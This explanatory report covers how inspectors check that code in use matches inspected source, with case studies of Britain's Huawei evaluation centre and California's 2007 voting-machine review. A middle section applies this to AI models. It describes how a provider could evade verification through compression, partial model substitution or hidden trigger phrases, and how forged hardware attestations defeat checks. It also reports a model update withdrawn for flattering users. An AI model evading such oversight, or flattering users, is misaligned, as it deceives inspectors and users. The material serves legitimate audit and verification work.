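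The inspectors also could not tell whether improvements in Britain extended to Huawei's other markets. In 2019 they had to examine five versions of its 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this. HCSEC therefore could not rely on inspections other countries might carry out.

In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported, but the Board found no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. By then the Board's discussions with Huawei focused on specific fixes, and it listed the transformation programme among the subjects of earlier years. The NCSC expected a new telecoms security law to deal with the broader weaknesses. Huawei's programme was due to run until 2023, so the seven reports cover little more than its first half. They show that the programme had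 achieved little by the end of 2020, but not whether it succeeded later.

### Was the Chinese state responsible?

In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It attributed them to poor engineering and poor "cyber security hygiene". The evidence fits that explanation well, since the faults ran through many product lines and some were already publicly known. A spy agency would probably avoid relying on publicly known faults because its rivals could find them too.

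The NCSC's judgement covers only the defects that HCSEC identified. It does not rule out backdoors in Huawei's equipment, because inspectors can miss a well-disguised one, and by the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched source code to binary for only eight product builds. Poor code would also help anyone who wanted to hide a backdoor, because one deliberate memory error would be hard to pick out among hundreds of accidental ones.

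China could exploit a flaw even if it was accidental. The Board warned that a range of attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities, whoever had caused them. An attacker with enough access might be able to read users' traffic or stop part of a network from working. Most British operators designed their networks to limit that access, and in 2020 the NCSC knew of no one having exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain.

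The inspectors' skill also affects how much comfort to take from the absence of a known backdoor. The Board repeatedly described HCSEC's researchers as "world-class". The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a sceptical blog post, asked "World class at what?" and repeated hearsay about serious difficulty in attracting good software engineers. Even if that were true, it would not undermine what HCSEC did find, because counting 70 copies of a library takes much less skill than finding a backdoor that a skilled programmer has hidden.

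### Huawei's response and the missing comparison

In its official statement on the 2019 report, Huawei said that it understood the concerns and took them "very seriously". It described the findings as vital input for its transformation programme. In a response published by Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's equipment, but the Board had not said this.

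Guo made a stronger point about Huawei's competitors. HCSEC examined only Huawei's products, so its findings cannot show whether other vendors' code was better. The NCSC compared Huawei with what it considered good industry practice, and the Board did not publish equivalent figures for any rival. If two vendors are equally careless, the one whose code has been open to specialists for years will have more known faults than the one whose code has stayed closed.

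As evidence that Huawei was better than its rivals, Guo said that the American firm Cigital had assessed the company every year since 2013 and rated it above the industry average in all 12 security practices it examined. But such practices may have little effect on the finished product. The HCSEC Oversight Board had noted that although Huawei imposed secure coding standards and made extensive use of commercial static analysis tools, the code it delivered had improved little.

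Guo's other comparison is more relevant because it involved source code. According to Huawei, firms including NCC Group in Britain, Synopsys in the United States and Nixu in Finland evaluated its base stations on 14 measures, and Huawei outperformed its rivals' communications products. Guo did not give the scores, name the rival products or say how the firms chose them, so outsiders cannot compare the results with HCSEC's.

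There is some evidence that other vendors had problems too. Guo pointed out that another supplier's equipment had caused a failure in December 2018 that left customers of the British operator O2 without data services for almost a day. That failure shows a rival could make a serious mistake, but it is weak evidence of the general quality of the rival's code. IT World Canada's *U.K. report find Huawei’s software development still creates security risks* reported that Ang Cui, who runs the American security company Red Balloon Security, was not surprised by the 2019 findings. In 2008 Cui and university colleagues had published research on vulnerabilities in routers and similar devices, including some from Huawei and its American competitor Cisco. The NCSC expected the new telecoms law to improve the security of every vendor's equipment, which suggests that it saw room for improvement beyond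 Huawei.

A fair comparison would have required running HCSEC's tools on a rival's 4G base station and counting the same things, such as unsafe calls and outdated copies of OpenSSL. Some of the findings are damaging even without that comparison. Huawei broke its own coding rules, shipped code with flaws that had been public for years, and weakened a product's defences while repairing it. These findings justified demanding better work from Huawei, but they could not show whether an operator would be safer buying from another vendor.

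## How can inspectors know that the code they read is the code in use?

HCSEC's inspectors read source code in Banbury, but the equipment in British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If the binaries did not match the source code, the inspectors might approve a program that nobody was using. A dishonest vendor could hand over clean source code and build its product from different code. A careless vendor could send the wrong version, and an intruder could tamper with the vendor's build machines without the vendor noticing. As Levsen (2017) pointed out in *Reproducible Builds everywhere*, people study source code but use binaries, and they usually have to trust that the binaries came from that source code.

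Inspectors can build the source code again and compare the result with the binary in use, but two builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has tampered with either.

### Why two builds of the same code differ

A programmer might include this line so that support staff can identify a product's version:

```
printf("Built on " __DATE__ " from " __FILE__);
```

The compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, replaces `__DATE__` with the date of the build and `__FILE__` with the location of the source file. If the vendor builds the program in March and an inspector rebuilds it in May, the two binaries will contain different text:

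```
Built on Mar 12 2018 from /home/release/login.c
Built on May 21 2018 from /inspection/vendor/login.c
```

The second line is longer, so it may also shift whatever follows it in the file. Compiler settings can cause larger differences. Under one setting, the compiler may copy a short function into every place that uses it so the program runs faster, while under another it keeps a single copy to save space. The two programs do the same job with different instructions.

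Inspectors usually begin by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has found a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not how, and the difference could be a date or a backdoor.

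Inspectors cannot dismiss even a small difference between binaries. Levsen gives the example of a flaw in sshd, a remote login program, that let attackers take complete control of the machine. The flawed binary differed from the corrected one by a single bit.

### How a reproducible build works

Reproducible Builds (2017), a project that began among developers of free software, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical copies, bit for bit. In practice this involves several steps:

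1. The vendor fixes the exact source code, including every component from other companies.
2. It records the build environment: the compiler, the other tools, their versions and their settings.
3. It removes anything that varies from one build to the next.
4. The inspector sets up the same environment on a separate, clean machine and builds the product.
5. The inspector compares the hash of the result with the hash of a binary taken from equipment in use, and investigates any mismatch.

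Much of the work is in the third step. In one week of November 2017, Reproducible Builds listed problems that included dates, file paths and a random memory address that had ended up in finished programs. The usual repairs are simple once someone has found the cause. Developers can give every build the same artificial date, replace the real file path with a standard one, and sort lists of files that different computers would read in different orders. The following month, Reproducible Builds recorded repairs of all three kinds, finished or under way.

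Edge (2017), in *Reproducible builds*, reported that the Reproducible Builds project wanted all software projects to offer this check. An inspector's machine could also be compromised, so it helps if several people can repeat the build independently. Lamb (2017), in *Free software activities in April 2017*, described the aim as letting third parties reach a consensus on whether someone had compromised a build.

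Britain asked Huawei for binary equivalence, which is slightly weaker than a reproducible build. The two binaries could differ as long as the inspectors could easily explain every difference. For example, they could accept a different build date after tracing it to a line like the one above. Binary equivalence takes more labour than a reproducible build, because someone has to trace every difference in every new version.

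### The attempt to match Huawei's binaries

The HCSEC Oversight Board said the British strategy had always included this check. HCSEC first attempted it in 2011, but a match was impossible because the source code from Huawei's headquarters was incomplete. The deliveries also contained a lot of code that never reached the finished product, so HCSEC wrote software to pick out the code that did. In 2016 the Board called binary equivalence "a very challenging requirement" but thought the early work showed promise.

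That December, Huawei promised to provide the full code and build environments and to deliver binary equivalence for all its products. Its engineers took over most of the manual work, leaving HCSEC to verify the results. The engineers soon confirmed that Huawei's build process was not repeatable. At the request of the NCSC and HCSEC, they then analysed four pilot products from different parts of the company: equipment at the operator's end of broadband lines, a 4G base station, the core of a mobile network, and an optical transmission system. All four had the same underlying problems.

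After a lot of work on all sides, the engineers could repeatably build the generally released version of the broadband product from source code. In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board expected British operators to install this version in due course, and expected Huawei to make the builds of all its products repeatable by the middle of 2020. By March 2019 no operator had been able to install the version, because it depended on particular versions of other software that their networks could not accommodate. After eight years, the only build HCSEC had matched was therefore not in use in Britain. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three pilot products, but HCSEC had not finished checking them.

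The Board asked HCSEC to find out why the work was going so badly. The inspectors found disorder throughout Huawei's build systems, which would have made a reliable match difficult even for an entirely honest vendor:

| What HCSEC found | How it could affect a rebuild |
|---|---|
| Build machines that still held source code and output from earlier jobs | Old files could end up in the new product |
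| The same tool installed several times on one machine | Inspectors might not know which copy Huawei had used |
| Compilers whose output varied from run to run, or with the machine's settings | The same source code could produce different binaries |
| Components with the same version number but significantly different contents | The version number would not identify the code |
| Components that went back to an older version in a newer product | A flaw that Huawei had repaired could return |

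In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that matching was "currently impractical at any useful scale". The NCSC and HCSEC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to continue. The failed attempt did show the NCSC that Huawei might not know what was in its own products. If Huawei could not say exactly what had gone into a build, it would struggle to trace the cause of a fault or confirm that it had removed one.

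Progress was better after that. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), and Huawei had promised that from December 2020 official releases of every carrier product it sold in Britain would have it too. A year later the board reported that Huawei had achieved binary equivalence for eight product builds during 2020, as expected, but did not say whether they were the same eight. The board also repeated Huawei's promise about all carrier products, but did not report how many had achieved binary equivalence since December.

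Eight builds were a small part of what the operators used. A match applies to one version of one product, and in 2019 the 5G base station alone had five versions. The NCSC also doubted that the progress would last. Huawei was producing the matches through a special project for Britain, but the NCSC wanted them to come automatically from Huawei's normal build process. A special project needs people to repeat the work for each release, and the vendor can end it once its customer stops asking.

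A match also could not help if an operator installed something that HCSEC had not inspected. One operator began using a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move to a version that HCSEC could evaluate. By July 2018 it had not moved.

Some engineers thought the standard was unfair. The Board had said that a modern engineering process would normally link source code to binaries as a side effect. In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list replied that real operating systems and device software seldom achieved this, and that it was wrong to demand it only of Huawei. The existence of a volunteer project devoted to the problem supports this view of the industry. But Britain had asked Huawei to explain differences between files, not to produce identical ones, and the leftover files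 and misleading version numbers would be faults at any company.

The Board said that linking source code to a binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". If HCSEC had perfectly matched the 4G base station's source code to its binary, it would have proved that operators were running the code with the unsafe functions and the outdated copies of OpenSSL. Without a match, inspectors can still examine the binary itself, as HCSEC did when it counted those functions, but they cannot apply what they learned from the source code to the equipment in use.

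### When the compiler is the attacker

Rebuilding also assumes that the build tools can be trusted. Levsen describes a live demonstration in which software deep in the operating system altered source code only in the computer's memory. The compiler therefore received the altered code, while the file on disk stayed unchanged.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a more lasting version of this attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award. It can be explained with the login check that secretly accepts "copperkettle":

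1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler recognises the login program, it adds the secret password to the binary.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who builds a new compiler uses the corrupted one to do it, so the new compiler contains the attack too and still adds the password to the login program. Reading every line of both programs' source code would not reveal the attack. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

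A reproducible build does not solve this problem by itself. If the vendor and the inspector use the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted binary, and the hashes will match.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a test for hidden code in a compiler. Suppose an inspector suspects compiler A and has its source code and an unrelated compiler, T. The inspector first uses T to compile A's source code. The result will differ from A's existing binary because T chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave as A's source code describes. The inspector then uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A contains no hidden code and its builds are repeatable, the second result should be identical to the binary that A produces from its own source code. Hidden code in A would cause a mismatch,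 unless T contained a corresponding attack.

Compiler T can be slow or old, since the inspector needs it only once. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and also detected a corrupted compiler written by another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk. But the method works only if the compiler gives the same output every time, and some of Huawei's tools did not. It also shows only that the compiler matches its source code, and someone still has to read that code.

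It therefore matters who supplies the tools. At its transparency centres, Kaspersky lets visitors compile its software from source code and compare the result with the public release. Kaspersky provides the infrastructure, its experts assist the visitors, and it may refuse a request that it thinks could cause a security breach. A visitor could strengthen the check by bringing the hash of a copy from an ordinary customer's computer. That would confirm that Kaspersky had not prepared a special binary for the visit, but the visitor would still be relying on Kaspersky's build machine. HCSEC rebuilt Huawei's products on its own premises, but it too depended on the vendor's build tools.

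Few security companies let customers rebuild the code and check it against public releases. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) compared 14 vendors and found that three advertised transparency centres and only Kaspersky and Cisco offered this check. Kaspersky (2026) listed the check among the features that it said set its centres apart, without mentioning Cisco's. The study based this part of its comparison on the vendors' documents and websites, so it establishes what they offer but not whether the checks work.

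### Matching an AI model to the one that users reach

An inspector could take a Huawei binary from a circuit board in an operator's network, but most users of a proprietary AI model never have a copy of it. They send requests to the company's servers, so the company controls both the copy an inspector examines and the copy the public uses.

An inspector can easily check whether two sets of weights are identical by hashing them, as with any other file, because changing one number among billions will change the hash. It is harder to decide what should count as the same model. Companies often serve compressed versions because they are cheaper to run. A compressed version may store each weight in four bits instead of 16. It can behave very similarly to the original, but its hash will be different.

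A model can also change faster than anyone could inspect it. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much. By comparison, Huawei was allowed 30 days just to deliver its source code to HCSEC.

Models with identical weights can behave differently depending on their instructions, the software that runs them and the tools they use. A company usually adds system instructions, text that the model receives before the user's request. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to these instructions. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of its Claude models to faults in the systems that run them, including a compiler error that sometimes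 made a model discard the most probable next word. Hashing the weights would not have revealed either problem. When a model uses tools such as web search, its answers also depend on what the tools return.

An inspector would therefore need a record of the weights, the compression, the system instructions, the tools and the serving software, and a rule for which changes require another inspection. The inspector would then have to check that the public was getting the recorded combination. The inspector could visit the data centre, choose a server at random and hash the weights it had loaded, much as NCSC officials chose a component for themselves in Shanghai. This could help, but it would cover only one server at one moment.

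#### Testing the answers

Statistical tests can check a model from outside, using only its answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether a commercial service's answers differed from those of a reference copy they ran themselves by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers to each prompt, their test had a median success rate of 77.4 per cent at detecting altered models, including compressed ones. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11 gave answers significantly different from those of the original models. Like a hash mismatch, such a result does not show the cause of the difference.

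An inspector with a reference copy could run this test while posing as an ordinary customer, which makes it hard for the company to prepare. The company could still cheat, because tests that rely only on text are weak against subtle changes, such as compressing the model or substituting another one for some requests, as Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Partial substitution is effective because the number of answers an inspector needs grows roughly with the square of the dilution. If the company uses the other model for one request in ten instead of every request, the inspector needs about a hundred times as many answers. Tests that used the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words worked better, but many services do not disclose those probabilities.

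A hidden trigger would be even harder to detect. If someone had trained the deployed model to misbehave only when given a particular phrase, its other answers could match those of the inspected model. The inspector would have to guess the phrase, as with "copperkettle".

If the company cooperates, the inspector can run a much stricter test. AI models normally choose each word partly at random, but the company and the inspector can agree to use the same random numbers. The inspector then reruns a sample of requests on the reference copy and should get almost the same words. Karvonen and colleagues (*DiFR*, 2025) could distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or parts of words). The inspector needs the model's weights, the full text the model received, and enough computing power to run the model.

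Running the same prompt through the same model twice may not produce exactly the same words, so AI servers have their own version of the repeatable-build problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab switched off a model's random choices, gave it the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the computer rounds its calculations. After the team rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate trial, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

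#### Asking the hardware

In hardware attestation, the server's processor produces a signed record of what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads into a protected area of memory, and that software can then hash the model's weights. The processor signs the hashes with its key. A user's device can then check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the version that the inspectors examined.

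Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of such a system with a Llama model in *Attestable Audits* (2025). An auditor's tests run inside the protected area, so the company does not have to show the auditor its weights, and the auditor does not have to show the company the tests. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. Attestation can also cover the system instructions and the serving software, if the designers have the chip hash them too.

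Attestation of one server doesn't show what software the others run, so a company could keep a few servers for inspectors and run different code on the ones the public uses. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for the AI features on its devices, avoids this by having the user's device check the server. The device sends a request only to a server that can attest to running software from a public list. A government could require something similar, but it would have to update the list of approved versions with every release.

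The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge attestations. The forged attestations also let them defeat the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That omission may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server and worries about hackers on the internet, but an inspector is concerned about the company that owns the data centre and can open the machines whenever it likes. The inspector would also need physical safeguards, such as seals on the servers or unannounced visits.

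## What did California's 2007 review of voting systems find, and what did the state do?

Britain's inspectors depended on an agreement with Huawei, but California's Elections Code required the Secretary of State to review voting systems periodically and allowed her to withdraw approval from any she found "defective, obsolete or otherwise unacceptable". A withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. The state had brought its presidential primary forward by four months, to 5 February 2008, so Debra Bowen, who became Secretary of State in January 2007, had until 3 August to withdraw approval from any system for that election.

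The six-month rule gave vendors a reason to hold back their code until the deadline had passed, because their systems could then keep their approval for the primary whatever inspectors found later.

### ES&S and the late code

Bowen planned to examine eight systems. Vendors withdrew four because they did not intend any California county to use those systems after 2007. Three systems, from Diebold Election Systems, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia Voting Systems, went through the full review. The eighth was InkaVote Plus, which Election Systems & Software (ES&S) supplied only to Los Angeles.

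On 26 March Bowen gave ES&S 30 days to provide a working system, its source code and payment for the review. She repeated the demand in May and twice in June. ES&S agreed to take part on 25 June and delivered the last items the next day, two months late, according to the California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*. Too little time remained to test the system before the review ended on 20 July, so Bowen had no findings against it. She withdrew its approval anyway, reasoning that ES&S had prevented a legally required review and that this alone made the system unacceptable.

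Shortly before Bowen announced this, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *More on the California Voting Machine Review* that vendors would learn to stall because they had suffered no consequences for refusing to cooperate. After the announcement, he acknowledged that she wanted to do the right thing, but he still thought she had no idea how to run a security review.

Bowen then hired a consulting firm to inspect the system, and the firm's subcontractor, atsec, read the InkaVote code and attacked the equipment. The testers removed the security seals with household chemicals and tools, without damaging them. They also decrypted the disc that carried the election's settings and switched off the feature that warns people who have voted for too many candidates. On 2 January 2008 Bowen approved the system again, but only for the way Los Angeles used it, with other equipment doing the official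 count. The primary was still almost five weeks away, so ES&S had not missed an election.

### Forty-two researchers and seven weeks

The state hired the University of California to review the other three systems. Matt Bishop of the Davis campus ran the red teams and a team that studied access for disabled voters. David Wagner of the Berkeley campus ran the teams that read source code and documents. Blaze counted 42 researchers in all. Six people read Diebold's source code, four read Hart's and eight read Sequoia's, according to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*.

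The accessibility team tested the machines with 45 voters who had various disabilities and language needs. None of the systems was fully accessible, although counties had bought many of the machines to help disabled people vote.

The work lasted from 31 May to 20 July. Sequoia's code arrived a week after the start, and the red team testing its system had only four weeks. Schneier quoted Bishop complaining that some documents had arrived on 13 July, too late to help the attackers. According to the activist Emily Levy's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems* (2007), Bishop told a public hearing on 30 July that one ballot box had not come until 18 July. He said the results should be treated as a lower bound, because everyone on the teams thought they would have found more with more time.

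The flaws the reviewers found were real, but because the review was hurried, a clean result would have been little evidence that the machines were secure. Schneier thought it was lucky that the machines were so bad. A somewhat better system might have passed the same review, and the state might then have declared it secure.

### What the code readers found

The three systems had a similar design. A computer at the county election office prepared the ballots and added up the results. Polling places had touchscreen machines, optical scanners that read paper ballots, or both. Memory cards or cables carried information between the office and the polling places, so one infected machine could infect the office computer, which could then infect all the others.

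#### Diebold

Wagner described how a virus could spread through a county that used Diebold's system:

1. Someone alters the data on one machine's memory card.
2. On election night, officials read the card at county headquarters. Flaws in the software that reads it let the virus take over the county's computers.
3. Before the next election, those computers write the virus to the memory cards for every polling place.

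The Diebold team thought that one skilled person with only temporary access to a single machine could plausibly carry out the attack, according to Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007).

Wagner also showed an example of Diebold's programming:

```
TCHAR name;
_stprintf(&name, _T("\\Storage Card\\%s"), findData.cFileName);
```

The first line reserves space for a single character. The second line writes a file's location into that space, starting with `\Storage Card\`, which is 14 characters long before the file's name is added. The program therefore overwrites neighbouring memory every time it runs these lines, even if nobody is attacking it. The eighty-character password space described earlier involves the same kind of mistake, but it overflows only when someone types too much.

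Diebold's touchscreens also endangered the secret ballot. They stored votes in the order people cast them and recorded the time of each one. An official with access to these records could compare them with the order in which people arrived at the polling place.

#### Hart

In Hart's system, the county office used a program called SERVO to back up the polling-place machines and check that nobody had tampered with them. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) found that an attacker could use a polling-place machine to attack SERVO while SERVO was checking that machine, and then use SERVO to reprogram every polling-place machine in the county. The four reviewers tested some parts of this attack separately but did not have time to try it from beginning to end.

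Hart's office computer could send a voting machine a command to replace its software, and the machine would carry it out without checking who had sent it. Anyone who connected to the right socket could send the same command. Inguva and colleagues emphasised that Hart had deliberately built in such features, so correcting programming errors would not remove them.

Hart's system stored votes in a scrambled order to protect the secret ballot. But it also calculated a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, for each vote and logged the checksums in the original order. Someone with both files could recalculate each vote's checksum, find it in the log, and work out when that vote was cast.

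#### Sequoia

Sequoia encrypted important data, but its machines apparently all used the same permanent keys. Someone who took apart a Sequoia machine in another state could therefore learn the keys that protected elections in every California county with the system. Blaze and colleagues could easily get around the encryption in every case they examined. Sequoia had also invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which in Wagner's example added three letters to the end of "sekret" and left the rest unchanged.

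Poll workers carried results from Sequoia's machines to the county office on cartridges. A worker could change the votes on a cartridge before officials counted them, and in some cases add false results for other polling places.

Blaze was struck by how ordinary the flaws were in all three systems. They came from basic mistakes, like the flaws HCSEC later found at Huawei, and he thought a deliberate backdoor would have been largely unnecessary.

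### What the attackers added

| System | Source code team | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold | A virus could spread by memory card; stored votes revealed the order of voting | Took over the county server with widely available software; got past locks; disabled a printer while the machine still recorded votes |
| Hart | One machine could lead to control of every machine in the county | Replaced machines' software; entered an undocumented account; overheard an audio ballot by radio from a distance |
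| Sequoia | Shared permanent keys; no reliable protection for results or software updates | Replaced machines' software through a cartridge; infected the office computer from a USB drive; got past seals |

The Sequoia red team built and tested a complete attack that combined several weaknesses (Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*). The attacker slips an infected USB drive among those officials use to prepare an election. When an official plugs it into the office computer, it silently installs a malicious program, which alters each cartridge the computer prepares. The cartridges then replace the software on the touchscreen machines.

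On election day, the altered machine changes some votes and prints the changed choices on the paper record that voters are supposed to check. If a voter notices, they can vote again, and the machine records votes correctly for a while. If most voters do not check, a later hand count of the paper will confirm the false result.

In another version, the machine prints the voter's real choices and displays a thank-you message. Once the voter has left, it prints "VOIDED" on the record and returns to the ballot, as if the voter had walked away without finishing. A poll worker, who isn't allowed to see the ballot, then follows the usual procedure for completing an abandoned one, and the machine records a different vote.

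The attackers found some things that source code could not have shown. The office computer automatically ran programs from USB drives because of how Sequoia had configured Windows. The team reached some critical parts of the voting machines by removing a few screws. They also attacked the software installed on the equipment, while the code readers could not confirm that the source code matched it.

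None of the Sequoia attacks required the source code. Vigna and colleagues copied the binary from a voting machine, analysed it and altered it to make their malicious versions. The code readers, however, could tell how far the problems extended and whether a quick repair would help. A successful attack through one cartridge might have a single cause that the vendor could correct. But Blaze and colleagues found that none of Sequoia's methods for sending results or updating software had reliable protection against tampering, so repairing one flaw would leave many others. Blaze concluded that the vendors would have to redesign all three systems from the ground up.

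### Why earlier testing had passed the systems

Before a county could use these systems, private laboratories had tested them against federal standards and the state had approved them. Evan Goldberg, Bowen's chief deputy, said this testing missed the flaws because the federal and state reviews "never included security", according to Lake County News' *Voting machines*.

The federal standards of 2002 did contain security rules, including one that prohibited most interpreted code, meaning instructions that a machine translates and carries out as it runs. Such code is risky because someone can add new instructions without replacing the machine's approved software. Sequoia's touchscreen nevertheless included a working interpreter. One of its commands set the machine's "protective counter", which Sequoia's representatives had called tamper-proof, and another could overwrite any file on the machine's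 internal memory card. The laboratory had either missed the interpreter or accepted it despite the rule.

The laboratories had also not thoroughly reviewed Diebold's AccuBasic scripts, small programs that accompanied its voting machines. Partly for this reason, California commissioned *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006), which it published in February 2006. The state therefore knew about this gap in federal testing almost 18 months before Bowen's decisions.

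Bishop told the hearing that the standards were inadequate and that there were questions about the laboratories' work, particularly Ciber's. Bowen described voters and counties as "victims of a federal certification process" that had not done its job. Congress had also pushed many counties into buying electronic machines with the Help America Vote Act of 2002.

Before each election, county officials cast sample votes on the machines and checked that they were counted correctly, but malicious software could easily pass this test. Sequoia's touchscreen had a separate mode for the test, so the red team wrote software that would count votes correctly in that mode and falsify the count during an election.

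An earlier security review of the Sequoia system had reached the wrong conclusion. Pacific Design Engineering examined the system for Alameda County in October 2006 and noticed several of the weaknesses that California's review later found, including permanent keys that someone with access to a machine could discover. But it judged the system "inherently secure", partly because the polling-place equipment did not run a publicly available operating system that attackers could study. California's red team found that Sequoia's private operating system made their attack easier, because its simple use of memory was easy to predict. The two reviews disagreed more about how serious the flaws were than about which flaws existed.

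### Were the tests realistic?

At the hearing on 30 July, the vendors objected to the conditions of the red-team tests. The source code reports were not yet public, because Bowen's staff were still checking them for sensitive details.

Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) argued that the review had ignored people and procedures, which elections depend on as well as equipment. Its representative, Steven Bennett, said the testers had examined the machines as if someone had left them in the street. He said counties had warehouse cameras and logs, and that tampering with the machines was a serious crime. Hart's representative wanted the state to consider how likely each attack was. He said paper ballots had weaknesses too, since a thief could distract a poll worker and steal some. Diebold complained that the state had not tested its latest software.

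The Sequoia attacks worked without the source code, so the researchers could convincingly answer the objection that no real attacker would have it. Blaze said the red teams succeeded because the machines' defenses did not work, rather than by cheating.

The argument about procedures is harder to settle. Bishop said that California's 58 counties each had their own procedures, that his teams had no time to study them, and that even the best procedure is worthless if people do not follow it. Bowen compared the review to calling a roofer, who inspects the roof rather than the buckets under the leaks. Both had good reasons for testing the equipment alone, but Blaze and colleagues acknowledged that whether the flaws were practical threats depended heavily on each county's precautions, which they had not examined. The reviewers showed what an attacker could do to an unguarded machine, but did not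 estimate how often an attacker would have access to one.

The red team had tested some of the precautions that Sequoia relied on, however, and had easily got past the seals that Sequoia's own representatives put on the machines. Bennett told the hearing that virus protection made it impossible for malicious software to get into the system, but the red team had already put malicious software on an office computer that Sequoia had supplied and set up.

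Bennett had a better answer to the software that cheated only outside test mode, which was California's use of parallel testing. Officials take a few machines out of service on election day and cast sample votes on them as real voters would. The machines would be in election mode, so the test would reveal the cheating. But an attacker could make the software cheat only after a ballot contained a rare combination of choices, much as the altered login check responds only to "copperkettle". The red team described an attack of this kind on another Sequoia machine but did not test it.

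County officials had a different complaint. Steve Weir, president of their state association, thought the reviewers should have said definitively whether the machines contained malicious code. Bowen had not asked them to look for it, because there was too little time for what she called a search for a needle in a haystack. Even with more time, the reviewers could not have ruled out well-hidden malicious code.

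### The decisions of 3 August

Bowen announced her decisions late on the last night the law allowed. She withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it under conditions, so each system's rules would be in a single document. The restrictions varied:

| Equipment | Permitted use in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens | Early voting, and one machine in each polling place for disabled voters |
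| Hart touchscreens | No limit on numbers, but stricter security and audits |
| Optical scanners from all three vendors | Continued use with stricter security and audits |
| InkaVote Plus | None until ES&S's system had passed a review |

Counties had to hand-count every ballot cast on a Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen. In close races they had to check more ballots by hand than usual, whatever equipment they used. They also had to reinstall the software on all their equipment, strengthen the security of their servers, block unneeded sockets and keep records of who had handled each machine. Bowen banned all modem and wireless connections.

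Reinstalling the software made sense given the red team's findings. Vigna and colleagues had found no way to tell which software version a Sequoia touchscreen was running, so a county could not check its machines and replace the software only on the bad ones. For InkaVote Plus, Bowen later required counties to get clean copies from the federal testing laboratory or her own office, not from the vendor.

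The hand count offered only partial protection. It would reveal a machine that printed one vote and recorded another, but not a machine that printed and recorded the same altered vote, if the voter didn't check the paper. At the hearing, one of Bowen's officials asked Bennett about a video of Nevada voters using Sequoia's paper records for the first time, in 2004. The official said Californian election officials had agreed that a significant number of voters did not look at the paper. Bennett knew of the video but said he was not aware of that agreement. The limit of one machine per polling place was probably the stronger measure, because it reduced the number of votes that any such attack could change.

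It is less clear why Bowen treated Hart more leniently. Goldberg said its system was less vulnerable to certain kinds of attack than the other two, but he did not say which kinds. The reviewers who read Hart's code thought one compromised machine could lead to control of a whole county, and Wagner said malicious code could spread like a virus in all three systems. The team examining Hart's system had not carried out its attack from beginning to end, which may have counted in the company's favour. But the team left part of the attack untested because of the deadline, so the gap was not evidence that the attack would fail.

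Some experts wanted Bowen to go further. Rubin (2007) argued in *California source code study results* that the reports should end the use of these machines in public elections. Bowen had a practical reason not to go that far, since the counties needed a way to run a primary in six months. She could restrict touchscreens because most Californians already voted on paper. She estimated that two-thirds to three-quarters of the 8.9 million people who voted in November 2006 had done so.

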